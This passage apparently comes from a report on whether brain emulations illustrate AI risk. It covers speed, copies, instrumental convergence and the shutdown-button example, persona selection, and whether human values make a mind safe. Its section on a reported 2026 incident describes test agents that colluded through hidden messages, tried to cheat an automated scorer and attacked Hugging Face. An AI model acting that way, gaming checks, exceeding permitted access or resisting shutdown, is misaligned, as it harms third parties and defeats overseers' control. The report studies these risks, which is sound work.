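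The formula is right only if the risk comes per subjective generation. Some of it might, since grievances and loyalties form in people's minds. But armies, factories and weapons take calendar time to build, so a generation that lasts eleven days would have little opportunity to fight a war. Hanson's point about shared institutions also applies, since the emulations' own property would depend on the laws that protected the humans. Caplan's argument is a reason to expect trouble sooner at higher speeds, but not a thousand times sooner.

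### Showing speed without scanning anyone

People can explain the speed of AI without using emulation as an example. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, shows audiences an extreme slow-motion film taken as a train pulls into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He then asks the audience to imagine AI systems all over the world that act ten million times faster than humans, so that humans would look to them like plants or rocks.

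He began doing this because stories about particular disasters weren't working. Listeners would think of a way to prevent the disaster he had described and conclude that there was no risk, so he would have to tell another. By his own account, he has tried the speed argument on about thirty people and shown the film to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, and those who saw the film spent longer thinking of their own examples. These are his own impressions, without random assignment or anyone else judging the results.

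The number is also doubtful. It appears to come from dividing a processor's billion cycles a second by the hundred or so times a second that a neuron can fire. But a computer needs a great many cycles to reproduce what a neuron does. The point would still hold with a far smaller number, because one viewer worked out from the frame rates that the film is slowed only about 26 times, and that is enough to make people look like statues.

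Critics also complained that the film encourages people to forget physical limits. Moving an object a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A military drone would fly no faster under AI control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, puts the reader on the side of the fast minds in his short story *That Alien Message*. People on Earth discover that their world is a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings. They have years to think for every moment that passes in their makers' world, and they use that time to get free. Unlike the film, the story gives the fast minds a motive that readers can share. It also avoids the difficulties of brain scanning, because the fast minds are humanity itself.

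The emulated engineer has some advantages over both. She is an individual with a job and a grudge, so one can ask at each step what she would do next and what she would need to do it. The film gives no reason why a fast system would harm anyone. According to a commenter on Critch's method, policymakers who hear a short argument for AI risk often suggest making the AI think like a human. An emulation already thinks like one, so the comparison lets listeners examine that suggestion directly. But the comparison is also easier to reject, because the listener first has to believe that somebody could copy a brain.

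### Do people find it easier to imagine?

Digital people aren't easy for everyone to imagine, and Karnofsky himself expects many readers to find them hard to take seriously until some basic questions are answered. His FAQ starts with the crude version of the American football player Jerry Rice in the video game *Madden NFL 98*. He asks readers to imagine the character becoming more and more realistic until it gives interviews and files its taxes as the real Rice would. *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* offers more help to people who can't picture such a world.

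Caplan, who knows Hanson's work well, writes in another Econlib (2016) post that he had to suspend his "technological disbelief" about emulation. AI specialists have been sceptical too. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports an older survey in which none of the highly cited AI researchers chose emulation as a promising approach to human-level AI, compared with 46 per cent of people at conferences on AGI. Readers can imagine an emulated person without expecting one to exist, but an example that sounds like science fiction may make the danger sound like science fiction too.

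The nearest thing to evidence about persuasion is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again.

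The arguments had little effect. In the main poll, 65 per cent of people kept the same estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate started at 24 per cent and rose by about 1.3 per cent. In an earlier round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. More reassuringly, it ranked third from last at raising their estimates, but the ratings evidently measured something other than the strength of the argument. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

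Emulation did not come up in any of the arguments, but two of the three that raised estimates most have something in common with it. One was that people who broadly agree today might, if AI gave them much more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic. The other was that events could move too fast for humans to make meaningful choices. Arguments about AI as a new species or as a competent agent with bad goals ranked lower. This might suggest that the public finds dangerous humans and high speeds more believable than hostile machines, which would make the emulated engineer a more believable example.

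The AI Impacts polls are very weak evidence. If the 500 people were divided evenly among the arguments, about 45 read each one, and of those roughly nine would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them. The whole ranking could have changed if a few people had answered differently. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, and did no careful analysis or error checking.

Less is known about experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them also worried least. Learning the ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out. According to the survey, data are also lacking on which arguments experts find most plausible.

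Nobody seems to have tested whether people find an emulated person easier to imagine than abstract software. The emulation's advantage may also have shrunk since language models came into daily use. Someone who has watched a program draft a plan and respond to objections to it needs less help imagining software that plans, and may find that program easier to believe in than a copied brain.

Researchers could test this properly and fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read about a dangerous emulated person, a dangerous AI with the same speed and number of copies, or an unrelated topic. They would then ask whether such a system could exist, whether it would be dangerous if it did, and whether AI made by training could be dangerous in the same way. Caplan's answers suggest why the last question has to be separate, since he would call the emulated engineer dangerous but still trust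 the robots.

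## Whether the lesson carries over to AI made by training

A hundred emulated copies of an ambitious engineer could ruin a firm because they would combine the advantages of software with her motives. They could work through the night, start every task rested, and be copied as fast as someone buys processors. They would also have her grudge against the directors, her wish to stay alive, and whatever scruples once kept her from forging a signature. AGI made by training would share the advantages of software. The comparison with emulations can't show whether it would also have motives like hers, because a faithful copy of a person has human motives by definition.

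### What comes with being digital

Any program can be copied, work in parallel, be restored from a saved state and run without rest, and trained systems are better at most of these than an emulation would be. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once from one stored set of connection strengths. Unlike the engineer, the model doesn't get tired, although it may work less well as the record of a long task grows. Developers can also pool what separate copies learn more easily, by training the next version of the model on records of many copies' work and then replacing all the copies with it.

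So anyone who thinks the engineer's speed and numbers would matter should think the same of a software AGI with her ability. Speed and numbers aren't enough without that ability, since ten thousand copies of a chess program can't run a firm. To be dangerous, the AGI would also need some reason to do harm, and having many copies wouldn't give it one. Caplan could fear emulated people and trust robots because he thought only the people would have such reasons.

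### The charge of projection

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao accepts that AI can do harm in the way that bridges, chemicals and nuclear weapons can, but he rejects the special fear that a machine will form its own intentions and pursue them against humanity. He argues that people invent the reasons for this fear by projecting themselves onto machines. They take traits that they find in themselves but can't define well, such as intention and general intelligence, and attribute enlarged versions of them to software. For example, someone notices that a program looks further ahead at the board game Go than any human, concludes that it is more intelligent, and then credits it with bigger intentions too. Rao says that by this standard a printed bus timetable arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead.

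He says such words mean something when people apply them to a machine only if there is something it is like to be that machine. A child's senses show it a real world, where it can touch what is close and only see what is far away, and it gradually learns to tell itself apart from the rest of that world. In his view, a model trained on the internet has only a junk heap of text and recordings that isn't about the world in this way.

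This objection hardly applies to the engineer. Rao allows, for the sake of argument, that a salamander might go on having experiences while somebody replaced its neurons one by one with silicon. Under the same assumption, the engineer, an emulated woman with a body and a remembered childhood, would easily pass his test. His argument is about whether conclusions about her carry over to a trained system, so a reader could find her frightening and still agree with him about chatbots.

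In a discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that if an AI needs a body to become a capable agent, people will sooner or later train one with a body. He expects people to eventually run much the same algorithms as the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, a hundred times faster and in as many copies as they like. This scenario is close to the emulation comparison, but it does not involve scanning a brain.

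In the comments on his essay, Rao argues that even an AI with a full experience of the world would be a normal engineering risk, and that more computing power doesn't make an agent better at dealing with the world. He has a point about computing power, since even a very fast engineer has to wait for concrete to harden. But he compares aligning such an AI to aligning with sharks or the Covid virus, and the virus comparison isn't reassuring, because the virus killed millions of people without wanting anything or, presumably, experiencing anything.

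Other people in the LessWrong discussion object that consciousness has little to do with the usual fears about AI, and they are right. If having an aim only means choosing whatever brings about a certain result, and trying something else when that fails, then people can check whether a program has an aim without knowing whether it feels anything. Rao is willing to say that a thermostat has a very simple kind of intention. He objects when people start with the thermostat and end up with something like the engineer's resentment. His warning is fair, and an argument that AI might seek power has to work without assuming that the AI feels resentment.

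### Reasons that need no feelings

Money, information, access to computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals could have reasons to seek them. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument among AI researchers. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. There is a small probability p that a nearby human will switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If a delivered coffee scores 1 and nothing else counts, the robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button however small p is, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

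Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook, replies that only a ridiculously stupid designer would leave out a safeguard. In the example, the designer could make pressing the button cost c points:

score for leaving the button alone = 1 − p

score for pressing it = 1 − c

The robot now presses only if c is smaller than p, so a large enough penalty solves the problem for this button. Richard Mallah, another participant, says there are too many such exceptions for designers to add each one. A robot penalized heavily for pressing the button might still lock the kitchen door.

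LeCun answers that people can add new penalties as problems appear, and that this is easier with machines than with humans because people can edit a machine's objective directly. He points out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Russell takes the same case as proof that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both readings are fair. Facebook could change the objective because the old system had no way of stopping it, but the worry is that more capable systems might be able to prevent such a change. TurnTrout's *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* dates the exchange to about 2019 and finds much confusion in it.

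Philosophers have since found a gap in the general argument. Money would help the engineer with nearly everything she wants, but she doesn't rob banks to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that, similarly, a machine won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it reach its goals. For a catastrophe, the machine must also care so little about everything else that it finds disempowering humanity acceptable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that "staying on is useful" doesn't lead to a catastrophic inability to switch systems off without substantial extra assumptions.

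*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a formal model of choice to argue that the idea of power-seeking by default contains some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a large fortune or a seat in parliament gives someone more power depends on what they mean to do with it. Tarsney finds that the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore more informative about a future superintelligence than about the systems people can study now.

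Russell's robot example meets the objection that we are projecting human traits onto AI, because the robot has a reason to resist shutdown but no human traits. How strong such reasons would be in a real trained system depends on the system's other aims, and neither the robot example nor the engineer example helps us estimate that.

### When a human picture reassures

Imagining a person can also make AI seem safer than it is. The engineer might abandon her plot because she felt sorry for a director, got bored, or wanted her sister to think well of her. Such feelings often fail to stop people, but offices rely on them to some extent. A trained system could do all her work without any of these feelings.

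People also judge strangers by signs that may mean nothing in a machine. A colleague who writes warm, careful emails is usually a warm and careful person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people act on an AI system's suggestions and judge them much as they would a human's, although human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind. A manager who watched the hundred copies for signs of anger might catch the engineer, but could miss a program that wrote politely while causing harm in pursuit of something no employee would want.

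The bias can also run the other way. Neuroscientist Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side in the debate, says people imagine machines killing their rivals because humans so often do, although killing rivals is not a common solution in nature.

AI researchers have the same difficulty. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with the attempts to find language in apes, and criticizes researchers for describing models as having beliefs and goals when their findings don't justify it. In one experiment, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". But this result doesn't show that models detect tests without being asked, or that they behave differently when they do.

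### Language models fall in between

Neither Russell's robot nor the engineer is much like the language models that people use today.

| | Emulated engineer | Today's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of abilities | One brain | Writing by a great many people, then training on tasks |
| Memories | One woman's life | No life of their own |
| Character | Hers | Many possible characters, one of which developers reinforce |
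| Learning a new job | By changing connections, if the update rules work | Mostly by rereading records |
| Processors per copy | 10,000 to 40,000 | About 8 to 16 for a large model |

Developers first train such a model to predict text, most of which people wrote. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that this teaches the model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms. Anthropic, where they work, published a plainer account, *The persona selection model*, with an example that is hard to explain otherwise. Anthropic's model Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

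If they are right, Rao's charge is somewhat weaker, because training, and not only readers, may put human motives into the machine. A model trained on thousands of stories about prisoners, rivals and doomed robots can produce what such a character would do next. If the model is connected to a bank account or a power station, that output can have real consequences even if the model doesn't fear death.

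However, a trained model's character is far less fixed than the engineer's. *Lessons from a Chimp* stresses that a model has no single personality and will take on many roles when prompted. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes the Assistant as a strange role, since most companies ask for someone cheerful, truthful and never embarrassing to the company, and leave the model to infer what kind of person that is. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* says that shaping a model's character is "more of an art than a science".

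*The persona selection model* also leaves open whether a model contains sources of agency outside the Assistant character, and how this might change in future. Further training on tasks rewards whatever succeeds, whether or not a person would have done it. Human psychology is therefore a sensible first guess about a language model, though it would not be for a chess program. It is still less reliable for a language model than for a copied brain.

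### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages, and many of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

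Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

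The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work that originated with it. The agents invented personal mailboxes, rules for sharing equipment and a way to prove who wrote a message. They also made mistakes. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong singled out an agent that judged the attack malicious and took no part.

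Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed, even given a very long time. This supports the claim that many copies can achieve more than one, although nobody ran the comparison. The group's work also shows that such cooperation doesn't depend on copying a person or on loyalty between her copies.

The agents' motives look less like the engineer's. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One that could have kept working for a long time hesitated, then reasoned under pressure from its peers that its chances were probably near zero anyway. An engineer who wanted to live would have refused, though Shulman's emulations, who put a shared project above their own survival, might have agreed. The behaviour fits instrumental reasoning better than a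 fear of death, because staying switched on is useful only while it serves some goal.

A commenter on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This explains much of what happened, but not why agents set up experiments whose results would arrive after their own runs had ended. One agent described this as altruistic in its reasoning. The agents may have done this because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators did not look into how the behaviour arose.

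They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part, to read most of the material. They caught it making mistakes, suspect it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and can't rule out that it misled them. The main numbers are probably sound, since they come from records the investigators could partly check, but the accounts of what particular agents were thinking deserve more caution.

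The agents did not show superintelligence. They spent days trying to get round a check on their methods that the scorer did not make. They depended on OpenAI's computers, and activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. They were apparently trying to pass a test, and the investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal impression of how fast things are moving, and there is no scale for measuring it.

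The incident is now a better example than the engineer for a listener who doubts that software can plan, cooperate or cheat. It happened on existing hardware, and the listener doesn't have to believe in brain scanning to accept it. It also makes the mistake Rao describes less likely, because people can look at what the agents did before deciding how human to call them.

The engineer is still useful for thinking about what thousands of copies with a capable adult's judgement would do. The incident doesn't show this because OpenAI's agents had poor judgement, and no other real event has shown it yet.

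## Why having human values is not the same as being safe for others

A capable adult normally has some sense of right and wrong, and many people find this reassuring when they think about emulations. A copy of the bridge engineer would know that forgery is wrong and that people grieve for their dead, because the engineer knew it. Programmers wouldn't have to work out how to teach it. The reassuring argument runs:

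1. A faithful emulation of a person has human values.
2. A system with human values will not harm humanity.
3. So a faithful emulation will not harm humanity.

The argument that an emulation would be safe because it has human values uses "human values" in two senses. An emulation would have human values in the sense of wanting whatever the scanned person wants, which might be a quiet house or revenge on a rival. Burglars also have human values in this sense, so having them doesn't make someone safe for others. For the argument to work, "human values" has to mean wanting what is good for people in general, which the scanned person may not want.

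Roger Dearnaley's LessWrong essay *3. Uploading* argues that having human values does not make a mind safe for others. Joseph Stalin, his example, had human desires but was very badly aligned with the people of Russia, and a perfect emulation of him would be too. Dearnaley adds that if humans were aligned with one another, they would never have bothered with locks or police. He says we have a separate word, love, for wanting other people to have what they want for themselves because it is unusual.

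He grants that most people have a working conscience, so a typical emulation would be less badly misaligned than a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a machine that would turn the whole world into paperclips. But his standard for alignment is extremely high. He thinks a well-aligned agent would be more like an angel than a person, with no selfish desires and no wish to survive except to go on helping.

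No emulation would meet that standard, but no surgeon or airline pilot meets it either, and people trust them with their lives. Whether an emulation is safe for others depends on how serious its faults are and on what prevents it from acting on them. If the copy is perfect and its values never change after the scan, any harm must come from the person who was scanned.

### A selfish person

The owner of the engineer's firm decides to have himself copied. He pays his staff on time, keeps his contracts and gives nothing to charity. As a living man, he does his neighbours little harm. In a LessWrong discussion titled *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one reader explains such people using Adam Smith's example of a baker who cares only about himself but still sells bread and obeys the law, because he needs customers and doesn't want to go to prison.

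Another reader replies that the economy also relies on people who wouldn't steal even if they were sure of getting away with it. The reader estimates that about 1 per cent of people would, and that they already do a lot of damage.

If a baker behaves well because he needs customers, he loses that reason when he no longer needs them. An emulation of him would be in that position if it had its own income, thousands of copies to do its work and no police force able to stop it. The baker himself may never have learned whether he had any other reason to be honest.

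Dearnaley doubts that an emulated person would be easy to satisfy, even though virtual palaces and servants would cost very little. People also want security, admiration, real houses for their living relatives and the power to make others do things their way. He points out that dictators who own a palace hardly ever retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely.

That list of desires is slightly reassuring about extinction, because a man who wants admirers needs people to admire him. A selfish emulation with unlimited power seems more likely to rule humanity than to exterminate it. But permanent rule by one man is also a catastrophe by this report's definition, even if he keeps everyone alive.

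### A sincere person whose views others reject

People can be dangerous without being selfish. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers people who sincerely want the world to be good but differ slightly about what that means. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile". For example, a powerful system that pursued nearly everything people care about but ignored boredom might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated for ever.

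Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning applies between humans. Some of his friends think endlessly repeated bliss would be fine, or wouldn't mind living in a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. If Yudkowsky is right about value, those friends would ruin the future if they controlled all of it.

The worry rests on an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two people's standards can agree closely about familiar choices. But somebody with enormous power has far more choices, and the two standards may disagree completely about the one that scores highest on the first person's standard. Carlsmith borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes between Balboa Park and West Oakland. After that the lines split, and a passenger who stays on may end up in Richmond or in Warm Springs, at opposite ends of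 the map.

Two kinds of utilitarian show how this can happen. A classical utilitarian adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, while a strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering. Suppose a hospital programme would add 10 units of happiness and remove 50 units of suffering. The classical utilitarian scores it at +60 and the negative utilitarian at +50, so both support it. Now suppose the world contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and somebody could painlessly end all life. The classical utilitarian scores this at −900 and the negative utilitarian at +100, so only the negative utilitarian supports it.

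These two could run the hospital together for forty years without their disagreement affecting a patient. But an emulation of the negative utilitarian with unlimited power could be a greater threat to human survival than the greedy owner, who would want people alive to admire him. More common convictions carry similar risks. Someone who believes that unbelievers face eternal torment would see a strong reason to stop anyone from leaving the faith.

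Carlsmith acknowledges that the case for small differences in values being fatal isn't airtight. He says its defenders need to explain when and why two standards stop agreeing. He also thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximiser. Some optimists expect people's values to converge if everyone thinks about them carefully enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

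A reader in the LessWrong discussion gives a better reply, pointing out that one person's values can refer to another's. The engineer may want her sister to have whatever her sister wants, even if they don't share a taste in music. However hard she pursues this wish, her aim is still what her sister wants. The reader thinks this could work with the right person, but isn't sure that the concern for others would survive long reflection.

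This reply answers much of the worry about people who respect other people's choices, but not the worry about people who believe that others want the wrong things. Even a respectful person has to decide whose wishes count when people want conflicting things.

Another reader suspects that people's grand theories mostly justify what they were going to do anyway. On this view, the negative utilitarian who had the chance to end all life would find some reason not to. Many people probably are like this, but some do act on their theories. If an emulation had unlimited power to act, it would be very important to know which kind of person had been copied.

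In the end, Carlsmith is less interested in whose values are best than in why anyone would have so much power. People can live together without agreeing exactly on what is good because none of them can remake the world alone. But he warns that dividing power among several agents doesn't help humans much if none of those agents cares about them.

### A kind person who makes a mistake

Even if the engineer is kind, respects other people's choices and asks them what they want before she builds, she can still be wrong about soil. If a living engineer misjudges a foundation, one bridge may fail, investigators find out why and other engineers change their designs. An emulation directing construction across a continent could repeat the mistake in thousands of bridges before the first one cracked.

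Critics of emulation worry less about failures like a collapsed bridge, which people can rebuild, than about mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a physics experiment with an unforeseen result or a well-meant decision to merge everyone into a single mind. Small risks add up over many such decisions, as they do in Caplan's argument about war. If each irreversible decision an emulation makes has a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, a hundred decisions carry a risk of about 1 per cent, and ten thousand carry a risk of about 63 per cent. Keeping the risk at 1 per cent over ten thousand decisions would require an error rate of about one in a million.

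Supporters reply that a much more capable emulated person would make fewer mistakes, because she could foresee and check more. This is reasonable, but her irreversible mistakes would still become more common unless her error rate fell as fast as the number of irreversible decisions rose. Running faster and being copied would increase that number immediately. They would also give her more time to check her work, but wouldn't remove a blind spot that all her copies shared. She would be much safer if she knew this about herself and left irreversible decisions to other people whenever she could.

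Kindness could also make an emulated person interfere too much. Dearnaley fears that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become an autocrat who micromanages other people's lives. If she could talk any smoker into quitting, she would probably do it, and then try to change how people ate.

### Does power change how people behave?

Power may change people as well as give them more opportunities. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt suggests that it makes people care less about others. Psychologists have tested this, with mixed results.

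Some of the best evidence for Acton's claim comes from an experiment with 478 students at a Swiss business school. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues randomly chose 162 of them as leaders, who decided how much real money they and their anonymous followers would get. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead take 50 points more, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers rather than one, and some had an extra option that gave them 150 points more and cost their followers 180.

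| Leader's position | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, no extra option | 39% |
| One follower, extra option | 59% |
| Three followers, no extra option | 61% |
| Three followers, extra option | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues explain their prediction with a model of what a leader gets out of each choice:

satisfaction = L + l·x − θ(p)·max(x − n, 0)

L is the leader's starting money, x is how much the leader takes, and l is the gain from each unit taken. n is the most that others consider fair to take, and θ(p) is the discomfort a leader with power p feels for each unit taken beyond n. A leader takes more than n only if l is larger than θ(p). If power reduces the discomfort, more leaders will take more than n.

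The results fit this model, but they also have a simpler explanation. The experimenters kept the followers' total loss in proportion to the leader's gain, so each of three followers lost only a third as much as a single follower would have, which may have felt less cruel. The extra option also tripled the prize. Students might therefore have behaved more selfishly even if their consciences hadn't changed. This explanation is no more reassuring about emulations, since an emulation could also do more harm without any change in its conscience.

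The second experiment, with 240 students, included a social norm. Before anyone became a leader, 81 per cent said that a responsible leader would choose the default split, and only 3 per cent named the selfish one. The experimenters told the leaders about this poll, but Government Executive (2014) reports that only about half of those with relatively little power kept to the norm. Leaders who had scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was worst in leaders with high testosterone.

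Other researchers have found no such effect, or even the reverse. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) reports five studies with 1,366 people in total. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 141 students to be managers or assistants at an imaginary art gallery, and gave the managers a say in their assistants' rewards. The managers were slightly less willing than the assistants to excuse cheating. In another, 178 adults wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. They then attempted puzzles, half of which had no solution, and reported how many they had solved in return for a small bonus. Remembering having power made no detectable difference to how much they lied. *When those who know do share* likewise found no good evidence that power makes people withhold useful information from their group, apart from a hint in one small experiment.

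Many studies of power rely on this sort of exercise, in which people remember or imagine having power. Bendahan and colleagues object that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and that remembering power differs from having it. Two experiments using the technique found that people led to feel powerful played golf and darts much better, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found little or no effect. This failure to replicate is a reason to distrust the technique, but it concerns physical skill, so it isn't evidence that power has no effect on people's morals.

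Being watched may also affect how generous people are. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022) showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse the desire for power or a documentary about China. Each person then divided money between themselves and a girl in need. The power film made people more generous, but the effect depended on whether the experimenter was present. Generosity that depends on being watched is a poor guide to how someone would act once other people's opinions no longer mattered.

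The people in these experiments had far less power than an emulation with power over humanity would have. The Swiss students who acted as leaders in the first experiment earned about $16 each in a quarter of an hour. Nobody could make their power permanent, use it to escape punishment, or seriously harm anyone. The experiments support only the modest conclusion that many ordinary people take more than their share when they can. They don't show how many would do something monstrous, because a person who takes a few extra dollars from a stranger might be horrified by the thought of ruling over other people.

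### Choosing the person to scan

Historical cases involve larger stakes, but nobody assigned power at random. Dearnaley says that very few autocrats have been even close to well aligned with their citizens, but he allows that they may be a biased sample, because ruthless people are more likely to seize power. If that bias explains most of their conduct, choosing carefully whom to emulate could make an emulation much safer, but it would help much less if power corrupts nearly everyone.

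Kim and Guinote favour the first explanation. In their surveys, people with authority at work scored higher on dominance, the tendency to get one's way by force of personality, and dominant people cheated more. Among 179 employees who reported the results of rigged dice throws, those with power lied more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took dominance into account. But the estimated effect of power fell only from 0.36 to 0.30, so the study may have been too small to separate the two causes.

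If dominant people tend to gain power, they will also tend to be the ones deciding whom to copy. Early emulations would be so expensive that only a government or a very rich company could run one, and it would choose someone who suited its own purposes. A defence ministry might want a brilliant weapons designer, and a company founder might want himself. An employer might prefer somebody obedient, as Caplan expects, but an obedient emulation would still be dangerous if the person giving it orders wanted to do harm.

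The scan would probably destroy the brain, which further limits the candidates to people who had already died and left well-preserved brains, or people willing to die for the chance of waking up as software. Nobody knows whether such volunteers would be kinder or more ambitious than average.

Even well-meaning people disagree about whom to upload first. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI alignment and wants emulation to succeed, suggests choosing the first few people partly for their skill at philosophy. A critic objected that such people would be unrepresentative, for example because philosophers are much more likely than other people to be atheists, and that nothing would oblige them to upload anyone else. Wyeth replied that if he were among the first, he would probably try to upload a lot of rationalists next, members of the online community where he was writing. Most people would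 probably do the same with their own friends.

Recognising the right person would also be hard. An honesty questionnaire did not identify which students would resist the temptations of power, and a long record of decent behaviour may not show how someone would act once other people could no longer object. One reader in the LessWrong discussion would bet that some people could have been trusted with absolute power, but that nobody could have identified them in advance.

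### What would make an emulation safe enough

Most people could hurt somebody today without getting caught, and don't. This is the best reason to hope that an ordinary emulation would restrain itself. But the hope is justified only if the restraint comes from the person's own conscience or sympathy, and lasts when nobody can punish or even criticise them. It probably would last in many people, but even a small minority in whom it failed would matter a great deal, because one person could do so much harm.

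Suppose 99 per cent of candidates would be safe. An emulation of one candidate chosen at random would then have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a laboratory emulated fifty different people, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 39 per cent, although the others might be able to stop it.

A carefully chosen person may still be much safer than a machine nobody understands. People who had worked with the engineer for thirty years would know how she behaved when she was tired, flattered or losing an argument. Nobody has comparable experience of a new kind of AI. But this assumes that the choosers want a decent person and that the copy is faithful. And if researchers could build software AGI that reliably did what people wanted, an emulated person with ambitions of her own might be the riskier choice.

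Dearnaley considers uploading more dangerous than AI, although he accepts that humans are less badly misaligned than a paperclip maximiser. He argues that engineers might one day build an AI without selfish desires, whereas removing them from an uploaded person would be technically harder and all the uploads would have to agree to it. This is a good argument for solving AI alignment first, if anyone can. It is much less persuasive if the alternative to uploading is an unaligned AI, and he gives no calculation to support his ranking.

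Wyeth is more hopeful because he asks whether an emulation would be aligned with the person it copies. He argues that a faster emulation of a person is proof that a smarter mind can be aligned with a less smart one. He believes his own emulation would still care about him and his family, and wouldn't scheme against him even if it ran much faster than he did. He thinks a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and would protect that person if it ever became all-powerful. He thinks the alignment could be nearly perfect for some people, though not all.

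This may well be true, although some people dislike themselves. But it only concerns alignment between a person and their own copy. Wyeth says so openly, since he doesn't believe there is a single set of "human values" to align a system with. An emulation of Stalin, for example, might have looked after Stalin very well and still been dangerous to everyone else.

Strangers would be protected only if the emulation cared about them too, or if they had emulations of their own. Wyeth prefers a world with many emulations, perhaps eventually one for everybody, in which the decent ones would band together against any that turned out to be evil, as people do now. That could work only if no emulation or small group gained a decisive lead before the others were running.

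## How an emulation's values could change

Suppose the laboratory chose well, and the engineer could be trusted with a great deal of power. Her emulation would start with her values but might not keep them. Value drift is a change in what someone cares about that their earlier self would not endorse. It could happen because the model of her brain was slightly wrong, because living as software changed her, because somebody tried to make her cleverer, or because she or her owner deliberately edited her mind.

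### Errors in the model

Update rules are hard to work out, so an early emulation would probably have some of them slightly wrong. A serious error in how neurons fire would tend to show at once, perhaps as slurred speech or a seizure, but an error in the update rules could go unnoticed for the first week and change the emulated person over the following year.

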